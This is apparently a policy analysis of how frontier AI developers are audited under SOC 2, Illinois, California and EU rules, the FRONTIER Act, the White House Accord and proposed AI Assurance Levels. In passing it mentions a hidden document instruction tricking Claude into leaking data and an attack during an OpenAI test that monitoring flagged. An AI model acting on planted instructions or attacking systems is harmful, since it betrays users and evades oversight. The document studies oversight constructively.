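*TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026), from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, sets out the services covered. Each statement is useful to an agency that handles residents' records but could mislead a hurried reader about safety.

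| What the scope text covers | What a reader might wrongly infer |
|---|---|
| Claude runs in a production environment with a SOC 2 Type II assessment | Accountants tested the model for dangerous abilities |
| Customers reach the programming interface through authenticated access | Someone with a valid account cannot misuse the model |
| One of the services keeps each organisation's data logically separate | Claude cannot leak data when a hidden instruction in a document tricks it |
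| Anthropic does not train on the interface's prompts and outputs by default | An outsider checked how Anthropic trains its models |
| The customer's console includes usage monitoring | An outsider confirmed that Anthropic detects people seeking weapons advice |

The description of the API covers "Claude large language models" without naming a version, and Anthropic has released several models since April, including Opus 5.5. Leaving out the version is reasonable in a data-security certificate, because the same access controls and logs can protect a customer's files whichever model reads them. But it would be a serious defect in a safety claim, since a new model may have abilities the old one lacked.

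The certificate therefore doesn't support Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 fall below CB-2, or its claims about alignment. It also doesn't cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic isn't being misleading, because the text describes only a cloud service. The risk is that a busy official will write "certified" on a form and never check what the certificate was for.

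### The allegations against Delve

SOC 2 depends on the accountant examining the evidence before reaching a conclusion. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for these examinations, of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that then approved the reports without proper checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The allegations also concern ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard.

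Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026) describes further claims in the post, including that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to the post, a leaked spreadsheet of draft reports showed that 99.8% of the SOC 2 drafts had the same text, including the grammatical mistakes. Nobody outside the dispute appears to have confirmed that figure. Much of a SOC 2 report is standard wording, so matching text is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than identical test results for companies with different systems would be.

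Delve first replied that it was an automation platform and that only independent, licensed auditors issued the final reports and opinions. It said it gave customers templates to help them document their procedures, not ready-made evidence. In April, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied that the company had provided sham audits. According to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, he said a malicious actor had bought Delve's service under false pretences, taken internal data and misrepresented it.

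Kaushik also said that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard". He apologised to customers and announced a new network of auditors, along with free repeat audits and security tests. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, parted ways with it. No court or regulator seems to have ruled publicly on the allegations, and neither the apology nor Y Combinator's decision proves them.

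If the central allegation were true, the same company would have prepared both management's side of the report and the accountant's opinion on it, so the accountant's signature would add nothing. A customer could hardly tell from the report, because an opinion looks the same whether it was written before or after the tests.

Compliance platforms can put pressure on auditors even when everyone is honest. An auditor who is strict with a client can lose that client's fee. If a platform sends the auditor fifty clients a year, a single complaint about slow or demanding work could lose the auditor all fifty. The Journal of Accountancy has published guidance on the threats to auditors' independence when they work with such providers.

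Customers could bear much of the harm from flawed certifications. The security research firm IANS (2026) warned in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* that companies relying on them might themselves face liability and regulatory trouble. For example, if a hospital chose a supplier because of a worthless report and patient records leaked, the hospital would still have to explain the leak to its patients.

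Accountants had already warned that promises of "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports could damage quality and objectivity, Journal of Accountancy reported. The AICPA issued guidance to help peer reviewers spot problems in SOC 2 work, and it planned wider oversight of those reviews from 1 June 2026, according to CertPro, a compliance company. It has also proposed new SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The extra oversight probably matters more here, because better criteria would not stop an auditor from skipping the tests.

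### When a certificate is worth having

These certificates work best for routine questions with observable answers. Records show whether a company closed an old account, approved a software change or restored a backup, and a second accountant could repeat the test. The criteria exist before the work starts, and an accountant who lies about the result can lose their licence. Most safety claims in system cards have none of these advantages.

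Price competition can make these audits less thorough. A company that needs a report only to get through a customer's purchasing process has little reason to pay for a thorough one. The customer's purchasing department may also accept a weak report if its rules require only that one exists. The auditee-pays problem is then harder to fix, because the audit's buyer and its main reader are both content with a weak one.

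None of the three schemes has a threshold for catastrophic risk comparable to CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical level. AIUC-1 includes controls on harm to society, but Zeltser warns that a vendor can satisfy some of them with documentation alone. An accountant could not fill this gap by testing more thoroughly against the existing criteria, because tests of password rules do not show whether a model can replace a weapons expert.

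The accountants' method could still help assess another part of the problem, how developers behave. For example, no outsider has publicly examined how OpenAI's staff handled the alert they received before the Hugging Face attack. Suppose OpenAI had promised that someone with authority to halt a test would review every such alert within an hour. An accountant could sample the alerts, compare the recorded times of each alert and its review, and report how often the company kept its promise, which is much the same work as checking when accounts were closed.

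A Type 2 examination of that kind would need written criteria for AI developers, and its scope would have to include unreleased models, which a customer-focused SOC 2 report may leave out. The report would also come too late to stop a particular attack, because the accountant issues it after the period ends. And the accountant could confirm that a qualified person reviewed the alert in time without knowing whether that person made the right decision. To judge the decision, the accountant would need help from people who understand the models, few of whom work for accounting firms.

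## Laws that require or register outside auditors in Illinois, California and the European Union

An accountant can check how quickly a developer reviews its alerts only if the developer agrees, but Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes how the act goes beyond the laws of California and New York by making developers hire an independent auditor. In September, California passed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. The European Union relies on outside testing, backed by officials who can investigate a model themselves.

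### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of each "large frontier developer". It uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53: more than 10^26 computing operations and annual revenue above $500 million. The two laws also impose similar duties concerning frameworks and model reports.

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could appear well after the duty starts. It also doesn't tie audits to model releases, so a developer could launch several models between audits.

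The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on frameworks, model reports and false statements. The auditor's report must:

- describe whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- explain any material deviations and recommend improvements;
- assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
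- describe the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest;
- carry the lead auditor's signature.

This is third-party attestation in ISO/IEC's sense, because the requirements exist beforehand and an outsider signs a conclusion about them. The act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", a term American accountants use for audits of financial statements, but it doesn't specify whether the auditor must provide reasonable or limited assurance. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both report substantial compliance.

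The auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, which must explain how the developer identifies and responds to serious incidents. The auditor does not directly check whether the developer reported those incidents to the state within the required 72 hours, because serious incidents fall under Section 15.

### Auditing a company against its own promises

The main objection to the Illinois audit is that the developer writes most of the criteria. The act lists ten subjects the framework must address, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the risks of using models inside the company, but it doesn't set the thresholds. Anthropic could make its CB-2 weapons threshold harder to reach, publish its reasons within 30 days and still pass the audit, as long as it tested its models and acted as the new framework required. An annual audit may encourage developers to promise less,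 because the auditor could find that they broke any precise commitment they made.

The audit would still settle disputes that outsiders can't settle now. In the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI alone had most of the evidence on how independently the model could act. An Illinois auditor could read that evidence and would have to report any material deviation, although the framework's ambiguous wording would remain a problem.

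Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to consider the developer's public claims as well as its procedures. If a developer left several failed tests out of a system card, the auditor could report a breach. But the ban has the same good-faith exception as SB 53, so an auditor could truthfully report compliance even if the developer's honest and reasonable judgement about CB-2 was wrong.

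The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools as an example of what can go wrong when an audit law is too narrow. The law appears to have changed employers' behavior little. Employers had considerable freedom to decide whether their software counted, and when Lucas Wright and colleagues later checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. Illinois covers developers based on their computing power and revenue, which gives them less room to avoid an audit, but they keep much of their freedom over what the audit measures.

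### Who the auditor works for

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor can still lose a client for reporting honestly, which is the pressure that distorted the Gujarat audits. Illinois doesn't assign auditors at random, pay them centrally or back-check their work. It also doesn't limit how many years in a row an auditor can serve the same developer, whereas even Gujarat's old scheme had a three-year limit. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could sell the same developer consulting services.

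Illinois collects fees from large developers, but only to cover the state's cost of administering the act. Lawmakers could have used the same system to pay auditors from a common fund.

The auditor is entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The act doesn't specifically mention staff interviews or access to the models, so an auditor might have to negotiate for both.

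### What Illinois and its residents see

The auditor gives the report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The developer decides what to redact, and may do so to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

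State officials can request access to the report, but again with the permitted redactions. The act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to have some, but it gives officials no clear right to demand one. An official who suspects that a developer has used a trade-secret claim to hide a bad finding may have to go to court.

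A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a false statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can sue. If an audit cost $2 million, for example, a developer would save money by skipping the first one and paying the penalty, though a large company would probably lose more from the bad publicity than it saved.

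These penalties apply to developers. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report, and Illinois has no list of approved auditors from which it could remove that auditor.

### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, which the state's Government Operations Agency must open by 1 January 2029, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes a review of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but not a test of a model's knowledge of viruses. An auditor working in California on an Illinois audit might also have to register, because a developer is likely to use much the same framework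 for both states.

Registered auditors have to follow rules on conduct:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, but reasonable pay for the audit is allowed.
- It may not audit systems or controls that it materially designed or operated for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who held a relevant job with the client in the previous 12 months.
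- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.
- The auditor must keep its evidence for at least ten years.

An earlier draft, which would have taken effect in 2027, also barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months after an audit. The final law has no such waiting period, so an auditor could apply for a job with the developer days after signing the report. But the final law is stricter in other respects, such as its ban on auditors reviewing their own work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) described the bill at an earlier stage as an enrolment process with certain minimum standards.

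Registration is much weaker than a licence, because the law doesn't require the agency to test an auditor's competence first. The auditor supplies its qualifications, its methods and a description of its services, and the agency publishes them with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, which could lead customers to think the state has vetted them.

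The agency, which is new to overseeing auditors, can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from many of the detailed rules if they follow their profession's own standards, and the state's established accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

The auditor's report must describe gaps in the evidence and limits on access, as METR did voluntarily in its reviews. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the client. A developer that commissioned an audit and disliked the result could keep it private unless another law required publication.

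### Voluntary verification and the liability question

The second California law, SB 813, covers "independent verification organizations", AI auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary and flexible framework. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing these auditors and procedures for suspending or removing them.

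The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a verification organisation accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The organisation must be free of the company's control and must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. SB 813 is closer to accreditation than AB 1405's register is, because the agency has to judge whether an applicant is good enough.

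Developers don't have to use these organisations, and they don't become liable merely for failing to meet a standard. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The wording doesn't require a designated organisation to have done the audit. The developer could present the audit as evidence that it took care, and the injured person could reply that the audit was too narrow or that the developer ignored warnings in it.

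The original proposal was far more generous to developers than the final law. A draft from spring 2025 would have given them a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model. The version that passed the Senate in January 2026 had "California AI Standards and Safety Commission" in its title, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026). The final law has no such commission and gives the work to an existing agency.

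The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that many calls for third-party assessment come from industry, and warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. The 2025 draft of SB 813 shows why that concern is reasonable. If certification blocks lawsuits, developers have an incentive to choose the most lenient certifier. The final law removes most of that benefit, but also gives developers less reason to pay for an assessment.

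A developer that already pays for outside reviews may want its rivals to bear the same cost, and clear rules are easier to plan for than a series of lawsuits, so industry support doesn't prove that a bill is weak. Industry was also divided over the Illinois bill, whose audit requirement remained contentious among some groups, according to FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. The bill had nonetheless passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

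### Outside evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The act mentions independent external testing as an option but doesn't require it.

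Companies can sign the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that don't sign have to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, a developer prepares a Model Report before putting a model with systemic risk on the European market. The report covers what the model can do, how the developer assessed and reduced the risks, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer gives the report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and may redact only what national security law requires, so the office sees far more than officials in Illinois would. The developer publishes a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive details.

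Besides running its own tests, the developer must bring in independent evaluators who meet requirements for expertise, information security and confidentiality. The developer chooses the evaluators, and must explain its choice in the Model Report and include any available reports they have written. The Code does not require them to give an opinion on the developer's overall verdict, so their work may be testing, like METR's on Opus 5.5, rather than attestation.

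A developer can go without outside evaluators in two situations:

1. The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions for a safe reference model. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer must know of no other difference that would raise the risk.
2. The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but could not appoint any. It then has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

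The first exemption saves evaluators from repeating work on a minor update. It resembles Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, although even a modest difference in results could be too large for the exemption to apply.

The second exemption addresses the shortage of qualified evaluators, which is a problem for all of these laws. The concession is realistic, but a developer could offer little time or unattractive terms and then report that nobody suitable had applied. Illinois makes no such exception, so a developer there might hire a weak auditor to avoid a penalty. However, developers in Illinois have until 2028, and an accounting firm can contract specialists instead of employing them. Firms are also more likely to train auditors once they know clients must buy audits, although Gujarat showed that having more auditors doesn't necessarily mean having good ones.

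### What the Commission can check itself

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It may request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

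The Commission can then require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information or refusing access. The Illinois act has no comparable provisions.

An evaluator appointed by the Commission would not depend on the developer for its fee or its next contract. This would remove the main weakness of having developers pay their own auditors, but only for the models the Commission decides to examine. The Commission also needs staff who can understand the evidence, and developers can offer them much higher salaries.

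### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a stricter arrangement than Illinois's. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* says the act supplies the text for one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. In September, it showed the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

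The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit against their own frameworks. The terms are much like those in Illinois, but auditors would have access to staff and systems as well as records. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation.

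The licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, which an Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad result. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model.

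"Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which would be very hard to assess. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $50 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 0.01%, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes, but if the chance is 0.03%, the expected loss is $15 billion and it fails. No evaluator today can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities.

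Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed. But the developer would still choose its verifier, so competition could also reward leniency, as it did among credit rating agencies. Losing a licence is a stronger deterrent than anything in the Illinois act, if officials notice poor work before a disaster.

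The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and the victim would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would risk a claim many times larger than everything they own. But this much protection would remove most of the financial penalty for a verifier who was merely careless.

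### One developer under the three regimes

A hypothetical developer, Alder, has $2 billion in annual revenue and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It sells the model in the United States and Europe and has signed the EU's Code. Alder makes four claims in 2029, when the rules in all three places are in force.

| Alder's claim | Illinois | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
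| "We followed our own framework" | An auditor Alder hired signs a conclusion, and the state and public see a redacted report | A registered auditor can attest to it if Alder asks, and reports to Alder | No outside attestation required, but the Commission can demand records |
| "Our new model cannot replace weapons experts" | The auditor checks that Alder did the promised tests and did not mislead the public | A verification organisation can assess it if Alder asks | Outside evaluators test the danger unless an exemption applies, and the AI Office sees the Model Report |
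| "Our filters block weapons requests" | The auditor checks that Alder maintains the safeguards it promised | As above | Alder explains its evidence to the AI Office, and the Commission can test the model |
| "Our unreleased model is safe to use internally" | The auditor checks Alder's rules for internal use, and the state receives Alder's confidential risk summaries | The state receives Alder's confidential summaries, with no attestation required | Probably outside the act if the model never reaches the European market |

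The first claim gets the strongest attestation because Alder's records can show whether it did what it promised. The European rules produce more useful evidence on the weapons claim, but the fullest account goes to officials in Brussels. A resident of Chicago can read a redacted audit and perhaps a summary of the European report, but neither has to contain an independent opinion that Alder's conclusion is correct.

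The penalties also differ greatly. A first violation in Illinois could cost Alder $1 million, or 0.05% of its revenue, while the highest European fine would be about $60 million.

Suppose a smaller rival, Birch, has trained an equally capable model but earns only $400 million a year. Illinois would not require Birch to have an audit. If an audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.5% of Birch's revenue, compared with 0.1% of Alder's, so the exemption spares Birch a proportionally larger expense. But Birch's model could do as much damage as Alder's, and a company that can pay to train such a model can probably afford an auditor.

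The EU's threshold depends on computing power, so Birch would have the same basic duties there as Alder. The Code does, however, let smaller companies ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. The FRONTIER Act would require Birch to have a compliance audit if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Counting spending as well as revenue is a better way to find companies that can afford both a dangerous model and an audit, since a developer may build its most capable system before it has many customers.

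## The White House Accord's external auditor and proposals to define independence

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, and the audit duty in Illinois does not begin until 2028. But on 29 September 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies each promised to bring in an outside auditor. In December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year. The Accord requires the auditors to be independent but doesn't define the word. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues proposed eight months before the Accord, contains the fullest attempt at a definition.

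### What the companies signed

Donald Trump signed the Accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, among them Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. The signed text has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of it. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems.
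2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

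The second and third layers ask the same question, first of insiders and then of an outsider.

The Accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies did accept in the text that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

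Other laws could still make the promise partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission could bring a deception case against a company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor, and Anthropic's new shareholders could also bring one against Anthropic. But a company that openly missed a deadline would not have deceived anyone.

### The deadlines agreed in December

The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Its members met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House's statement, which lists SpaceX instead of xAI.

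| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

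Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems fair, because journalists can ask on 1 January whether each company has an auditor. But neither report names an auditor for any of the six, and the commitments CNA quotes would not require a company to say whom it hired.

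The companies also gave themselves only four weeks. Few organisations can examine a leading AI developer, so the quickest choice is a firm the developer already knows. That firm would need less time to learn the systems, but it might also have a relationship to protect.

The auditor is due a month before the standards it will apply, so at first it may have no requirements to attest against. An auditor hired in December could usefully warn a company in January that a draft standard was too vague. But if it wrote the standard, it would later be checking its own work. California's new register of auditors will forbid this for controls that an auditor materially designed.

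On cryptography, the White House's statement also says that officials and the companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." AI companies therefore helped vouch for the safety of their industry's own discoveries. The claim may well be true, but its wording doesn't rule out a later or narrower threat.

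### What "independent external auditor or evaluator" leaves open

The Accord's text lists no qualifications for the external auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They know the technology best, but they would also be writing the rules for their own audits.

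The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs. An evaluator tests a model, while an auditor checks an organisation's claims and practices against evidence. In September the companies promised an assessment of whether their controls worked, so a test of a model's abilities should not have been enough to meet that promise. The December phrase, "monitor model safety", is vague enough to cover almost any outside testing, perhaps including the testing some of the companies already arrange.

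The Accord's external auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, which limits the scope of the audit. For example, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert before the Hugging Face attack, and staff saw no need to stop the test. An auditor could truthfully have reported that detection had operated as intended. A SOC 2 Type 2 report also includes an opinion on whether the company designed its controls suitably, which the Accord does not call for.

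The companies also left open who chooses the auditor. American law gives the board's audit committee that job for a listed company's financial accounts, so that managers cannot dismiss an accountant they dislike. The Accord's board committee receives the auditor's reports, but the text doesn't give it the power to hire, pay or replace the auditor. Adding that power would cost almost nothing and would help a good deal, provided that the committee's directors were independent of management.

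The remaining gap is publication, because the reports go to the board even though the companies say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence. Customers would learn that an auditor existed and perhaps that the company was satisfied with the result. The Center for Democracy and Technology has warned that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than people. That warning applies here because, after an accident, a developer could cite the auditor's existence without showing what the auditor had found.

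### A government review with unpublished rules

Separately from the Accord, the federal government examines some models before release. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the order as a shift from the administration's hands-off approach. The order also directs agencies to develop benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities and create a clearinghouse for reviewing and sharing information about security vulnerabilities.

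On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other developers at the White House to end confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the government did not publish the resulting rulebook.

Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and questions about weapons can be dangerous in themselves. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the procedure, including which models qualify, how long the review takes, and what happens after a bad result. Without that information, if a developer announced that its model had been through federal review, the public could not tell whether that meant a month of hard testing or a short conversation.

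Secrecy also affects competition, because a company that was at the meeting can plan a release around the rules, while a smaller one may have to guess what the government expects. It might also lead a private auditor hired under the Accord to repeat the government's tests or wrongly assume that officials had tested for a danger.

### Four levels of audit

The Accord does not specify how thorough the auditor's investigation must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without verification. The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the last column gives the paper's assessment as of January 2026.

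| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

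At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system. It queries several versions of the model through the developer's API and can switch some safety filters on and off. It also reads a limited number of internal documents, interviews a few key staff, and largely accepts the company's written statements at face value. An auditor at this level could discover that a model writes working attack code when asked in a standard way, but could miss an ability that only skilled prompting brings out, a safety rule that staff ignore, or a model that the company never mentioned. It could also miss any deliberate concealment. The paper concedes that some other fields would not call this an audit.

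METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 through the interface. Its test looked much like AAL-1, though METR asked a narrower question.

At AAL-2, the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It gets partial access to the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company used its computing power. It interviews staff in several departments, reruns some of the company's tests, and confirms that the model it studied is the one customers are using. This should expose careless work and selective reporting of favourable results. The auditor still assumes that its samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

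An audit's reliability depends heavily on who chooses the sample. Suppose a developer has 40 internal model versions, and one runs without safeguards. An auditor who picks eight at random has an 80% chance of missing it. If the developer suggests which eight to test, the chance of missing it could be 100%, and the auditor's report would read the same either way.

At AAL-3, all of a company's activities are in scope unless someone shows why one should not be. The auditors can inspect the models in full, read internal messages about safety, and examine any decision they choose. They also check for missing information through compute accounting, which compares the work the company's chips could have done with the work its records show. If the chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and the records account for 92, the other eight might be idle time or a hidden training run. Auditors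 at this level would detect most concealment, but they could still miss a scheme in which insiders had tampered with the monitoring equipment or several parties had conspired.

AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several separately chosen teams inspect at short notice, hardware produces records that reveal any tampering, and informants can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues borrow here from arms control and suggest that such audits could one day verify an agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion could still work.

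The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. By that standard, some of the Accord's signatories should already be aiming for AAL-2, although an AAL-1 audit would apparently satisfy the Accord. Cost can't be the main obstacle, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, enough to pay for more than 16,000 audits at $5 million each.

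Access is a harder problem because an auditor with a full view of a model could leak or lose something that a rival or hostile government badly wants, and each additional team increases that risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the developer's offices or inside secure computing environments where neither side can see more than it needs. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such environment with OpenMined, but so far only on small models that customers don't use. Until the method works at full scale, a developer can refuse deep access for partly sound reasons, and outsiders will struggle to judge which of those reasons are sound.

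The four levels describe only how much an auditor could see, a weakness they share with most grading schemes. A careless auditor with full access may learn less than a good one with an ordinary account. The estimate of several million dollars a year for AAL-4 looks low for a company with several large data centres, since that sum has to pay for multiple teams and physical hardware testing.

### Shares, fees and former colleagues

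More access does not help if the auditor would prefer not to find problems. Brundage and colleagues propose four main safeguards adapted from finance, aviation and information security.

Under the first proposal, a lead auditor may not directly own shares in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team must disclose what they own. The paper does not ban other team members from holding shares, because many of the people who understand frontier AI used to work for these companies and received shares as pay. When a company is private, they may be unable to sell at short notice. Anthropic's listing in November has made this easier to solve in its case, but has created a smaller problem because auditors may now own a little of Anthropic through an ordinary index fund. The paper suggests adapting existing rules on such indirect holdings, and a small stake in a broad fund seems too weak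 an incentive to worry about.

An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client for a material share of its revenue. Other industries typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm that earned all its income equally from the Accord's six signatories would get 16.7% from each, exceeding both limits. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and ten to come down to 10%. The paper recognises this difficulty and suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could also serve smaller AI companies.

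A large accounting firm would easily pass the revenue test but would probably have to hire or borrow most of the technical expertise. A firm with many AI clients would also know the secrets of competing developers, so each developer would have a reason to tell it less.

Cooling-off periods apply to people who move between developers and audit firms in either direction. In a small field, a long ban could exclude too many of the people who know how the systems work. Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee join an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, while someone else leads the audit and takes responsibility for it. This is a reasonable compromise, although a lead auditor who cannot follow the technical work may sign whatever the subcontractor writes. The paper mentions evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings.

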